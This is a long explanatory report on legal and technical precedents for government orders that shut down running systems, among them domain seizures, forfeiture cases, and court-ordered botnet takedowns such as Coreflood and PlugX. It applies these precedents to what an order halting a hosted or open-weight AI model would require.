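# Government orders to shut down running computer systems: legal and technical precedents, and what an order to halt an AI model would require

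## What a shutdown order is and what it has to reach

A shutdown order is a binding command from a government or a court to stop a system that is already running. Governments have aimed such orders at websites, broadcasters, phone networks and aircraft. In June 2026 Anthropic took two frontier AI models (among the most capable of their time) offline worldwide within hours of a letter from the US government, as AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the same night. A shutdown order needs an official or judge with the legal power to issue it and an addressee, the person or company legally required to carry it out. The addressee may not own the system but must control some part that the system cannot run without. If the government acts before the other side has been heard, a court may later review whether it was entitled to do so.

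### Stopping a system that people already use

A shutdown order stops a system that is already in use. Suppose a regulator suspects a fault in a type of aircraft. If it refuses to certify the next version or bans new sales, the planes already in service will keep flying. If it fines the manufacturer, the manufacturer may pay and carry on. Of the regulator's options, only an order to ground the fleet is a shutdown order, because it stops planes on which passengers have already booked seats.

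The distinction matters because a regulator that wrongly stops a service takes away something people already use, while one that wrongly refuses a licence delays a benefit nobody has yet. On the other hand, an argument over a new licence can run for months without hurting anyone, but a dangerous system that is already running may do damage until the argument is settled.

The name of a measure is a poor guide to which kind it is. The June 2026 letter barred only foreign nationals from the models, but the company switched them off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three months earlier, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Although that sounds harsher, it had a narrower effect. The department cancelled its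 contracts, began removing Anthropic's Claude models from its own systems and barred its contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This was a ban on purchases, and Claude kept running for everyone else.

### The instruments

Six legal instruments do most of the work:

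- **Ex parte court order:** a judge who has heard only the side asking for it commands someone to act or to stop, often through a temporary restraining order, which holds until both sides can appear.
- **Seizure warrant:** a judge authorises officers to take property connected with a crime, which can include a server or a domain name.
- **Licence revocation:** a regulator withdraws the permission without which the operator may not lawfully run the system.
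- **Immediate-effect agency order:** an agency issues a command that binds at once and holds any hearing afterwards.
- **Sanctions listing:** a government, in the United States usually through the Treasury, puts a target on a list, and people under its jurisdiction may no longer deal with that target.
- **Export-licence letter:** the US Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a named item (lawyers call this an "is informed" letter).

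The first two need a judge before anyone acts. An agency can use the other four on its own authority, and a judge gets involved only if someone sues. Revocation can still be slow, because statutes commonly give a licence holder notice and a chance to respond first. The June 2026 letter didn't need a judge's approval because it came from the Commerce Department, as a US official confirmed to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

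The instruments also differ in whom they bind. A court or agency order is usually addressed to a named party. A sanctions listing binds everyone under the government's jurisdiction who might deal with the target, and each of them has to work out what to stop doing.

The recipient of an order can ask a court for a stay, which suspends the order during the challenge. Courts grant stays sparingly, especially when the government cites national security. Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington for a stay of the supply-chain designation on 11 March 2026. The court refused four weeks later, weighing what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with military procurement in wartime. It expedited the case but did not rule until 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. By then the designation had been in force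 for more than six months.

### Choke points

Legal authority achieves nothing unless the addressee controls a choke point, a component that a system cannot run or be reached without. For an online service the chain looks roughly like this:

user → domain name → network route → login → server → chip → power

The user types a name. The domain name system, a directory for the internet, translates it into a numerical address, and network operators carry the request to that address. A login system checks whether the user may come in. A server, which is a computer in a data centre, then does the work on its chips, and the chips need electricity. (Real services are messier. The login check itself runs on a server, for instance, and an app may skip the domain name altogether.)

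Blocking access close to the user is easy to order but also easy to evade. The registry for an ending such as .com can make a site unreachable by changing one entry in its master list of names, but the server keeps running, and its owner can bring the site back under another name. A network operator can block only the traffic it carries, and users can often get around the block by relaying their traffic through another country.

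An operator can cut access most precisely at the login, where it can block one customer, one country or everybody without affecting its other services. But normally only the operator can do this, so the government depends on a company that is both willing and subject to its courts.

Shutting off the server, the chip or the power supply stops the computation itself. It may also stop much else, since one machine can serve many customers and one power line feeds a whole building. The loss of lawful services that the order did not target is a collateral shutdown, and the risk is greater when officials shut off a component that many systems share.

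Where an AI model sits on this chain depends on who holds its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. With a hosted model, users send requests over the internet while the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partners. The developer can therefore close the login or stop inference (running the trained model to produce output) on those servers. Both models that went offline in June 2026 were available as hosted models.

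The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Each copy then has its own server, chips and power supply, controlled by someone the developer may not know, and the copies share no login that could be closed. A government could order the developer to take down the download page, but copies already made would keep working.

Stopping inference also leaves the weights in place, so it is easy to reverse if the order was a mistake, but whoever holds the weights can start the model again.

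### Acting before a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without "due process of law", and companies have that protection too. Due process normally includes some kind of hearing, but holding one before a shutdown gives a dangerous system more time to run.

The general test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a U.S. Supreme Court case about disability benefits. Eldridge had received federal disability payments since 1968. In 1972 a state agency reviewed his answers to a questionnaire and reports from his doctor and a psychiatrist. It then wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended, gave its reasons, and invited him to send more information. He disputed the finding by letter, but the agency did not change its mind, and the payments stopped. Two lower courts held that he should have had a full hearing, with evidence, before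 losing the payments. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two.

Some form of hearing must come before the government takes property for good, the Court held. What it owes someone before a first, provisional loss depends on three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how far further safeguards would reduce that risk;
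3. the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the further safeguards.

In Eldridge's case the Court reasoned that disability payments, unlike welfare, do not depend on need, and that a claimant who eventually wins gets back pay, though it conceded that the wait could exceed a year. It also reasoned that a live hearing would add little because most of these decisions rest on doctors' written reports. The parties disagreed about how often the agency erred, with figures ranging from 3.3 percent overall to 58.6 percent of certain appealed decisions. The Court also expected that nearly everyone would ask for a hearing if asking kept the payments coming. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and were sleeping in one bed.

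The same factors give a less clear answer for a running online service. An operator is not compensated for customers lost during a wrongful shutdown, and evidence that software is dangerous is rarely as routine as a medical report. Both points favour a hearing before the shutdown. But the system may do harm in the meantime, and preventing that harm can be a far weightier interest than avoiding the cost of some extra hearings. The test includes no rule for weighing these factors, so a court would have to do it case by case.

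*Mathews* is also not a precedent for government action with no warning at all. Eldridge had no trial-like hearing before his payments stopped, but he did have notice, a statement of reasons and the chance to answer in writing. The June 2026 letter, by contrast, gave no specifics of the security concern behind it, according to Anthropic.

One legal precedent for a shutdown order comes from a dispute over 47 barrels of poultry. On 2 October 1906, health inspectors went to a cold-storage warehouse in Chicago, declared the poultry unfit to eat and demanded it for destruction. A city ordinance required inspectors to seize and destroy rotten food on the spot and did not provide for a hearing. The company refused, saying that the poultry was wholesome and that the ordinance denied it due process. The inspectors then blocked the whole warehouse, which held about two million dollars' worth of goods,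 and threatened to arrest anyone who moved anything in or out.

In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the city's ordinance, ruling that a city may destroy dangerous food first and give the owner a hearing afterwards, in a lawsuit against the officials. The inspectors' opinion would carry no special weight in that lawsuit, and they would have to convince a jury that the food had been bad. The LSU Law Center's *Emergency Decisionmaking* summarizes the doctrine as "action first, review later" and still uses contaminated food as its example.

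The company made two good arguments. The first was that frozen poultry would keep for three months, which left ample time for a hearing. The Court answered that someone would have to guard the barrels in the meantime, at some expense and perhaps without success, and that it was mainly for the legislature to judge whether the danger was pressing enough to skip the hearing. The company's second argument was that destroying the poultry would destroy the proof that it had been wholesome. This is less of a problem when an AI model is shut down, because the weights survive and experts can still test them. The promise of a lawsuit afterwards offers less protection today, because officials now have immunities that make such suits hard to win.

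The U.S. Supreme Court treated the blockade of the warehouse differently, writing that stopping the entire business to get at 47 barrels "would seem to have been arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The company's lawyer had chosen not to press the point, so the Court did not rule on it. The remark is still an early objection to collateral shutdown, and the same objection could be raised against any order that closes a whole service to reach one part of it.

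Two courts disagreed in 2026 about how much urgency the government must prove to act without a hearing. The rulings came in parallel suits by Anthropic over the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found no emergency that would excuse the lack of a hearing, since the Pentagon had used Claude on the disputed terms for over a year and planned to take six months to remove it. Lin ruled for Anthropic again in August. In September the appeals court in Washington, deciding under a separate statute, rejected the due process claim by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as open in November. Neither suit concerned a shutdown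 order, but the disagreement leaves unclear whether a government that cites national security for such an order must also show that it had no time for a hearing.

Orders against a website, a broadcaster or a chatbot also raise a free speech objection. A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. US courts presume that such an order is unconstitutional, and the government has a heavy burden to justify it.

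### Six intervals

"Within hours" may describe the whole process of an order, from start to finish, or only its last step. Dividing the time into six intervals makes cases easier to compare.

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | the danger arises | an authority learns of it |
| Decision | the authority learns of it | officials decide to stop the system |
| Legal authorisation | officials decide | a judge or agency issues a binding order |
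| Delivery | the order exists | the addressee receives it |
| Execution | the addressee receives it | the system is off |
| Verification | the system is off | someone other than the addressee confirms it |

The length of the fifth interval is the execution time. In June 2026 it was at most slightly more than five hours. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and the AP report that the models were offline is timestamped 10:36 pm. The intervals for detection and decision had started earlier.

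Any of the six can hold up the rest. In Chicago, the ordinance had settled the legal authorisation years in advance, and delivering the order only required walking into a warehouse, but execution stalled because the company would not hand over the barrels. With a hosted AI model, verification may be the difficult one. Anyone can send a request and see it fail, but an inspector would need access to the servers to find out whether the developer is still running the model for its own staff.

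## Domain name seizures

When a government seizes a domain name, anyone who types it sees a different page, usually with a government seal and a notice. US authorities have seized domains used for pirate sports streams, malware and fake celebrity pornography. They can seize hundreds of names at once, within a day, and have made some large mistakes in doing so.

### From name to server

The owner of a domain name buys it from a registrar, a retailer such as GoDaddy. The registrar enters the name in the registry's master list. The registry for .com is Verisign, a company in Virginia. When someone types example.com into a browser, the lookup goes roughly like this:

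1. The browser passes the name to a resolver, a lookup service that the user's internet provider usually runs.
2. The resolver finds out who keeps the list for .com and asks Verisign's servers about example.com.
3. Verisign's servers reply with the site's name servers, which are the machines that hold its address record.
4. One of those name servers gives the site's numerical address.
5. The browser connects to that address, and the server there sends the page.

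A seizure at the registry changes only the reply in step 3. For example, the U.S. District Court's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2026) covered cfake.com and socfake.com, two addresses for a site with thousands of fake nude images of celebrities. It required Verisign to replace the site's name servers with a pair the government had chosen, which would lead visitors to a seizure notice. Verisign also had to lock both entries against further changes and spread the new information "as quickly as practicable". It did not have to do anything to the site's server, which it had no way to access.

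A Homeland Security agent swore to the facts by telephone on 5 June 2026, and a magistrate judge in New Jersey issued the warrant at 2:23 that afternoon. The investigation had begun by February, when agents interviewed one of the people shown in the images.

After a seizure, the operator can register another name in minutes, and a US warrant may not reach the new name if a foreign registry runs its top-level domain. Seizing an AI developer's domain would have similar limits. It would cut off most users of a hosted model, because apps, like browsers, find the developer's servers by name, but the model would keep running and the developer could move it to a new address.

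### Forfeiture law

Domain name seizures rest on the legal theory that a domain name is property, and that the government may confiscate it if it was used in a crime, just as it may confiscate a car used to deliver drugs. US law has two versions of this theory.

Civil forfeiture is a lawsuit over the property itself, and the government can win it without convicting anybody. The main provisions for copyright cases are in title 18 of the US Code. Section 2323 covers any property that someone used, or intended to use, to commit or facilitate criminal copyright infringement. Section 981(b) lets the Attorney General seize such property before the lawsuit is over, normally with a warrant. When deciding whether to issue one, the judge hears only from the government and needs to find just probable cause, which is roughly a reasonable basis for believing the property is connected with the crime.

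Criminal forfeiture is part of a convicted person's sentence, but here too the government can seize property before prosecuting anyone. Under section 853(f) of title 21, the judge must find probable cause to believe that the property would be subject to forfeiture upon conviction, and that a restraining order might not keep it available until then. The cfake warrant was issued under this section, although the agent named no suspect and a privacy service hid the owner's identity in the public records. The agent argued that a restraining order might not be enough because the names could return to the market and be registered again. Agents have also claimed both kinds of forfeiture in the same affidavit, as the piracy news site TorrentFreak's *HSI Agent Details Pirate Site Domain Seizure Mechanism in Affidavits* (2023) describes.

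The owner of a seized domain name can file a claim to get it back, and the government then has 90 days to sue. The case of Rojadirecta, a Spanish website that collected links to live sports streams, shows how slow this can be. A magistrate judge in New York issued warrants for rojadirecta.com and rojadirecta.org on 31 January 2011, and agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) carried them out the next day. The Digital Media Law Project notes that the warrants covered only the names, not the servers. The owner, Puerto 80, filed its claim on 22 March, and the government sued 87 days later.

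Puerto 80 also asked the court to return the names immediately. The law allows this if, among other conditions, the seizure causes the owner "substantial hardship", and the company said its traffic had fallen by 32 percent. Judge Paul Crotty refused in August (*Puerto 80 Projects, S.L.U. v. United States of America*, 2011), mainly because Rojadirecta had already moved to names ending in .me, .es and .in, which the US government could not seize but Americans could still visit. The company had also not shown that it was losing significant revenue.

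Under this reasoning, an owner who evades a seizure has a weaker claim of hardship, and so a weaker case for getting the name back, than one who stays offline. The reasoning also causes difficulty for the government, because if the site was still running with about two thirds of its traffic, the seizure had not done much to stop the alleged crime.

### Probable cause and protected speech

Puerto 80 also made a constitutional argument, based on *Fort Wayne Books v. Indiana* (1989). Indiana officials had used a racketeering law to seize adult bookstores and their contents before any trial, on probable cause to believe that the shops sold obscene material. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional because the public would lose access to books that might turn out to be lawful. Police may take a copy of a book as evidence, but probable cause isn't enough to remove books or films from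 circulation. Puerto 80 quoted the Court on this point in its appeal, according to Techdirt's *Puerto 80 Appeals*. It argued that the government had similarly cut off access to its users' forums, which included political discussion.

Prosecutors Bharara, Frey and Lan (2011) replied in *Brief for the United States of America* that the crime in *Fort Wayne Books* depended on what the books expressed, whereas copyright infringement is a kind of theft. They relied instead on *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court allowed New York to close an adult bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. They argued that the seizure was not a prior restraint because Rojadirecta's users could still chat on the site's new domains, just as the bookseller could sell the same books elsewhere. They conceded that another precedent they relied on had rested partly on the fact that the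 owner had received more process than an ex parte warrant provides.

The comparison with theft works reasonably well for the links, since copyright infringement is not protected speech, but less well for the forums, which also became unreachable at the old addresses. Crotty did not discuss *Fort Wayne Books*. He found it "clearly disingenuous" to deny that the site's main purpose was to catalogue links to copyrighted events, and left the free speech question for a later stage of the case.

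The case never reached that stage because the government dropped it on 29 August 2012, as the European digital rights network EDRi's *Rojadirecta gets back seized domains after 18 months* (2012) reported. Puerto 80's appeal was still pending, according to the American digital rights group EFF, so the appeals court did not settle the matter. Even after the dismissal, the site's operators had to ask Verisign and the registry for .org to restore the domain names, according to their statement on a mailing list of ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system.

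The prosecutors' answer would be harder to give in the cfake case, where the offence is publishing a "digital forgery" of a real person without consent. Whether an image qualifies depends partly on what it depicts and whether that is a matter of public concern. An order against a chatbot because of what it writes would raise the same difficulty.

### Seizures that went wrong

The largest official mistake happened on the evening of Friday 11 February 2011, when ICE and the Justice Department seized mooo.com while seizing the domains of child abuse websites. Mooo.com was a shared domain belonging to FreeDNS, a service that let people create their own subdomains, such as alice.mooo.com, and point them at their own servers. The seizure took down about 84,000 of these subdomains. Visitors to blogs and personal pages saw a banner about the penalties for child pornography, according to HuffPost's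 *U.S. Anti-Child Pornography Operation Accidentally Shuts Down 84,000 Sites*.

The reversal came a day and a half later, but the banners took three more days to disappear fully. Such delays are normal in the domain name system because resolvers temporarily keep copies of old answers to save time. Four days after the seizure, the Justice Department's *Federal Courts Order Seizure of Website Domains* (2011) announced warrants against ten domain names without listing them.

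A registrar or registry could not have avoided this by making the change more carefully, because its records have one entry for mooo.com and none for the names under it. Those names are stored on FreeDNS's own name servers, so only FreeDNS could have removed the name of a single offending page and left the rest alone.

Microsoft ran into much the same problem in June 2014 through a private lawsuit. No-IP gives people a fixed name for a home computer whose numerical address keeps changing. Criminals were using some of these names to control malware, and Microsoft obtained an ex parte court order for the domains containing them, which also contained lawful users' names. Microsoft planned to block the criminals' names and pass lawful traffic through, but much of the lawful traffic did not get through, and millions of hostnames (full names such as alice.mooo.com) were disrupted. No-IP got its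 domains back within days.

Mistakes about the law took far longer to correct. ICE seized Dajaz1.com, a popular hip hop blog, over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2010 for alleged copyright infringement. Artists and record labels had sent the blog many of the songs in question, according to EFF, which helped get the court records unsealed. The government then obtained three secret extensions of its deadline to file a forfeiture case. It told the judge it was waiting for copyright holders, and later the Recording Industry Association of America, to evaluate a sample of the blog's content and answer other questions.

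The extensions did not cover the whole period. One ran out on 13 September 2011, and the judge did not sign the next until 19 September. The last expired on 11 November, about a month before the government returned the name. Techdirt worked this out from the unsealed records in *Judge Lets Feds Censor Blog For Over A Year* (2012). ICE's only explanation was that "the appropriate and just result was to decline to pursue judicial forfeiture", as quoted in Techdirt's *ICE Admits To Returning Domain While RIAA Threatens Dajaz1* (2011).

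The owner of Dajaz1 had waited 13 months without a hearing. Officials fixed the mooo.com mistake over a weekend, probably in part because anyone who visited a mooo.com blog could see that something had gone wrong. With Dajaz1, someone had to persuade the government that its legal case was bad, and the secrecy of the extensions kept the owner, who had the best reason to try, out of court.

### Lumma Stealer and the seizures of 2026

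Lumma Stealer is malware that takes passwords, bank details and cryptocurrency wallets from infected computers. Its main developer, based in Russia, sells other criminals access to the malware. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) reports more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in the two months to 16 May 2025.

Microsoft sued in a federal court in Atlanta on 13 May and obtained a sealed order against about 2,300 domains. *The Lumma Seizure* (2025), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, explains that this temporary restraining order required third parties running the domains to give Microsoft control of them. More than 1,300 domains were to go to Microsoft's sinkholes, so that infected computers would contact Microsoft instead of the criminals. Cloudflare, GMO Registry and several security companies helped take down infrastructure, and Europol and a Japanese cybercrime centre helped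 suspend the infrastructure in their regions.

Meanwhile, Justice Department prosecutors in northern Texas targeted the login pages through which Lumma's customers used the malware. The government seized two domains on 19 May. According to the Justice Department, the administrators told customers about three replacements on 20 May, and the government seized those the next day. Microsoft said the whole operation aimed to slow attacks and reduce the criminals' revenue.

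Courts can issue orders of this kind quickly. In June 2026 Microsoft brought a similar case in Florida over two other malware families, Amadey and StealC. The docket on Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) dates the complaint 10 June and the restraining order 11 June. Microsoft published its notice to the unnamed defendants on 24 June. Between the order and the notice, police and private companies acted against 142 domains and 326 servers in a joint operation that also covered other malware, according to Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026).

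In 2026, the seizures closest in scale to Lumma came during the football World Cup. On 26 June the US government announced that it had seized nearly 400 sites showing pirated matches. It filed the supporting affidavit in Virginia the same day. By 20 July it had seized more than 1,000 domains in three rounds, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes More than 1,000 Internet Domains* (2026). In December 2022, during the previous men's World Cup, agents seized 71 domains in ten days, according to the IPR Center, a US government body that coordinates intellectual property enforcement.

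The government published no list of the seized domains in June, but outsiders could partly reconstruct one because anyone can look up a domain's name servers. TorrentFreak's *Feds Seize Domain Names of Nearly 400 Pirate Sports Streaming Sites* (2026) found dozens of names that had just switched to the servers the US government uses for seizures. All ended in .com, .org or .name, which American organisations run. One, futbollibreonline.com, had received about 166,000 visits the month before. A site with a similar name under .su, an ending run from Russia, had more than 73 million visits a month and stayed online. The number of seized domains is therefore a poor measure of how much piracy the operation stopped.

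The large streaming portals also came back after the first seizures of 2022 by quickly switching to new domain names, and agents then seized some of those too, as TorrentFreak's *U.S. Doubles Down and Seizes Comeback Domains of Pirate Sites* (2022) reported.

Malware poses a further problem because seizing a domain does not remove it from computers that are already infected. US authorities therefore did both in a November 2026 operation against Gootloader, a program that gave ransomware gangs a way into their victims' computers. They seized its US domain names and, with a court's permission, removed the malware from more than 100 servers, according to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026).

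## Court orders against botnets

A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Seizing the criminals' domain names or servers leaves the malware running on those computers. In April 2011, a federal court in Connecticut let the US government send a command to computers in the Coreflood botnet to stop the malware. The order became a precedent for switching off software on the computers of people who are neither suspects nor parties to the case.

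### Command-and-control servers and sinkholes

In most botnets, the malware gets its instructions from a command-and-control server that the criminals run. The malware's code contains the server's domain name or IP address. The malware contacts the server regularly, and the server may reply with a command to send spam, copy passwords or install a newer version of the malware.

If police or a company gains control of that name or address, they can direct the traffic to their own server, known as a sinkhole. A basic sinkhole records where the requests come from, so that internet providers can warn their customers, and keeps the criminals from reaching the computers through that address. It does not send the computers any commands.

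In February 2010, Microsoft sued 27 unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia over the domains of Waledac, a botnet that sent spam. It asked for an ex parte order because the operators could have moved the botnet to new domains if they had heard about the case. On 22 February the court ordered 277 .com domains cut off. Verisign had nothing to do with the spam, but it carried out the order because it ran the .com registry. Microsoft said at the time that the computers in the botnet were still infected.

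A company that sues over a botnet has to show a legal wrong against itself. A later order for Microsoft, *Order to Show Cause re Preliminary Injunction*, lists claims under the main US anti-hacking statute and trademark law, along with older claims such as trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's movable property). In 2025, Google used the anti-hacking statute and a racketeering law to obtain a *Preliminary Injunction Order* from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York against BadBox 2.0, a botnet of over ten million devices.

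### The Coreflood stop command

The Coreflood botnet stole banking passwords and other private data. By 2008 it had spread to about 378,000 PCs, some of them in hospitals and government offices, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2011). On 11 April 2011 prosecutors filed a civil complaint against 13 "John Does", the unknown people behind it. The next day the court issued a temporary restraining order, and the government seized five command-and-control servers and the botnet's domains and started two substitute servers, according to the Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011).

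A substitute server is a sinkhole that answers. The exchange with an infected computer went like this:

1. The computer starts up, and Coreflood starts with it.
2. Coreflood looks up one of its domains and reaches the substitute server, because the domain's records now point there.
3. Coreflood sends a request for instructions, which the government called a beacon.
4. If the request seems to come from the United States, the server replies with a command to stop.
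5. Coreflood stops running but stays on the disk.

Coreflood started again whenever an owner restarted an infected computer, so the server had to keep sending the stop command. The government therefore needed an order that would last longer than a temporary restraining order, which normally expires after 14 days. On 25 April, Judge Vanessa Bryant replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which can remain in force while a case is pending.

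The criminals had built the stop command into Coreflood for their own use. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) pointed out that it also worked for the government because the malware was old and did not check who was sending commands. Many newer botnets did check. Coreflood is a limited precedent for AI because a court could have a stop command sent to scattered copies of a model only if those copies regularly asked a server for instructions. An ordinary copy of an open-weight model has no need to do so.

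The US District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Preliminary Injunction* (2011) forbids the John Does from running Coreflood on other people's computers, but it does not rely on them to obey. It directs the US Marshal, with help from the FBI, to set up the substitute server. It also requires registries, registrars and other domain name companies to send Coreflood's traffic to that server and to lock the accounts. The order is not addressed to the owners of the infected computers, but it gives them some protection. Officials may send commands only to computers they reasonably believe to be in the United States, and they may keep only the address, network port and time of what a computer transmits.

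Two sections of title 18 of the US Code gave the court its power. Section 1345 lets the government sue to stop certain frauds, including wire fraud and bank fraud, and section 2521 does the same for illegal interception of communications. The injunction cites section 2511, which defines the interception offence, rather than section 2521. Under both 1345 and 2521, a judge may issue a restraining order or take "such other action" as is warranted to prevent a continuing and substantial injury. Neither section mentions botnets or stop commands, so the government needed a judge willing to read a general power broadly. The government was unopposed because the defendants never appeared.

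The court also had to address the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures and usually requires a warrant. Bryant relied on the "special needs" doctrine, which excuses officials from the warrant requirement when they have a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement, as when a school searches a pupil's bag. Here the purpose was to protect the public and carry out "community caretaking", a term from cases about police dealing with broken-down cars. Bryant found the intrusion minimal and reasonable.

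The injunction gives this reasoning in two sentences, and a later U.S. Supreme Court decision has weakened part of it. In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), the Court held that community caretaking alone does not justify police entering a home without a warrant. Sending a command to a home computer is a much smaller intrusion than entering the home, but the government would now find the argument harder to make.

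Beacons from infected US computers fell from about 800,000 on 13 April to fewer than 100,000 on 22 April, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently*. One machine might restart several times a day and another not at all, so these figures don't measure the number of infected computers. 22 April was also Good Friday, when some office computers were probably off. The government did not know how many computers were infected because, under limits that protected the owners' privacy, it was not collecting the data needed to tell them apart. This made the result harder to verify.

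Beacons fell by nearly 90 percent in the United States, where the server sent the stop command, and by a little more than 75 percent abroad, where it did not. The Justice Department argued that this difference showed the command was working. The decline abroad also suggests that most of the drop had other causes. Without its servers, Coreflood could no longer update itself, so antivirus companies everywhere had time to add detection for it. The FBI had also warned more victims in the United States than abroad.

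The stop command was more clearly useful for preventing theft in the meantime. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware was no longer running, staff could investigate and repair the machines without first having to stop data leaks.

The government asked for each victim's permission before deleting Coreflood, and gave the organisations it could identify a form for consenting in writing to an uninstall command. By June the FBI had sent about 19,000 of these commands to the computers of 24 victims, none of whom reported any harm, according to Krebs on Security. The FBI then wanted to turn off the substitute server, which needed constant monitoring. Agent Kenneth Keller told the court that Coreflood would start running again on the remaining infected computers, but that the criminals could not easily reach them without the seized domains.

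### One warrant for many districts

Coreflood was a civil case. In a criminal investigation, agents normally get a warrant before searching a computer, and until December 2016 a magistrate judge could generally issue one only for property in the judge's own district. The United States has 94 federal districts, and a botnet may have victims in most of them.

The FBI ran into this limit when it investigated Playpen, a child pornography forum with more than 150,000 users. It used a single warrant from Virginia to search the computers of thousands of users around the world by sending them its own software. In *United States v. Werdene* (2018), a case against a user in Pennsylvania, an appeals court held that the warrant had violated the old rule but still let prosecutors use the evidence, according to Justia's summary.

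By then the rule had changed. The Justice Department had recommended an amendment in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets*, partly with botnets in mind. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now lets one magistrate judge authorise remote searches inside and outside the district if

- agents are investigating a violation of section 1030(a)(5) of title 18, which makes it a crime to damage computers with malicious code, among other means;
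- the computers to be searched are ones that somebody has damaged without authorisation;
- those computers are in five or more districts.

The judge must sit in a district where activities related to the crime may have occurred. Prosecutors in Alaska used the new rule in 2017 against the Kelihos botnet. Besides the warrant, they requested a civil restraining order under the same two sections used in the Coreflood case, as the Justice Department's *United States' Memorandum of Law* shows.

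The second condition would prevent agents from using this provision to remotely delete an open-weight model that someone has downloaded and runs at home, because nobody has damaged that computer. The provision might apply if a model, or a person using one, had broken into other people's computers and was running copies of the model there.

The rule also refers to searching computers and seizing or copying information, but not to deleting it. The FBI deals with this by treating the malware as the thing it seizes, as in its *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for a warrant against the PlugX malware. This stretches the meaning of "seize", since agents who delete a file do not take it anywhere, although the owner does lose it.

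### From stopping malware to deleting it

In January 2021, police outside the United States, working with the FBI, took over the servers of Emotet, malware that let other criminals into company networks. They replaced the malware on the servers with their own file. Infected computers downloaded the file as a routine update, and it cut them off from the criminals. German police had set a removal date of 25 April, which gave owners three months to look for anything else that Emotet had let in.

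In December 2023 the FBI disrupted the KV botnet, which consisted of hundreds of small office and home routers in the United States. Most were old Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates. Hackers working for the Chinese state had used the routers to hide the origin of their attacks on American infrastructure. Agents deleted the malware from the routers and blocked their contact with the devices that controlled the botnet, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*.

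These changes were temporary. An owner could undo the blocking by restarting the router. This guarded against mistakes but left the router open to reinfection.

PlugX, another tool used by hackers whom the Chinese government paid, spread through USB drives. One variant received commands from a server at a single IP address, and French police gained access to that server. PlugX had a built-in "self-delete" command that made the malware delete the files it had created and the settings that launched it when the computer started. The malware then stopped running and launched a small script that deleted the program and then itself. The FBI used the French server to request the IP address of each infected computer, then sent the command to those in the United States.

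The Justice Department announced in January 2025 that the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. At least 45,000 US internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but the same computer can appear under many addresses, so it is hard to tell what share of infected US computers the operation cleaned. Partners in ten other countries sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*.

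In April 2026 the FBI went beyond removing malware and changed the settings on hacked routers. Russian military intelligence had broken into thousands of TP-Link routers worldwide and altered their settings, so that some users who tried to open their email reached a fake page that stole their passwords. According to the Justice Department, the FBI sent the US routers commands that restored the settings, blocked the hackers' way in and collected evidence about them. Owners could reverse the FBI's changes by resetting the router or logging in to its settings page.

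In the Gootloader operation of November 2026, agents cleaned servers that included hacked WordPress sites, whose owners were themselves victims. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, worked with internet providers to warn owners of infected systems more generally and help them clean up. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and the Justice Department linked it to ransomware attacks that cost 44 American victims about $28.8 million.

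### Owners who have done nothing wrong

People with infected computers have usually broken no law, and they may reasonably object to the government changing their machines. SecurityWeek noted that the owners of the PlugX computers didn't know about the operation while it was happening. A badly written command could damage a computer that a hospital or an airport depends on, and the judge who approves the command has heard only from the government.

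The owners also have little opportunity to contest the warrant later. *Challenging Government Hacking in Criminal Cases* (2017), a guide from the ACLU, EFF and National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, is for defendants, who can ask a court to exclude evidence obtained through hacking. An owner whose computer the FBI has cleaned faces no charges and so has no trial in which to contest the warrant. Few courts are therefore likely to hear both sides on these warrants.

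The government replies that its commands do very little. In the PlugX case, the FBI said that it had tested the self-delete command and that the command did not affect legitimate files or transmit their contents. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre, helped test the commands for the TP-Link routers. The warrants cover particular malware and a short list of actions. Afterwards, the FBI asks internet providers to notify the devices' owners, since it often has only an IP address for them.

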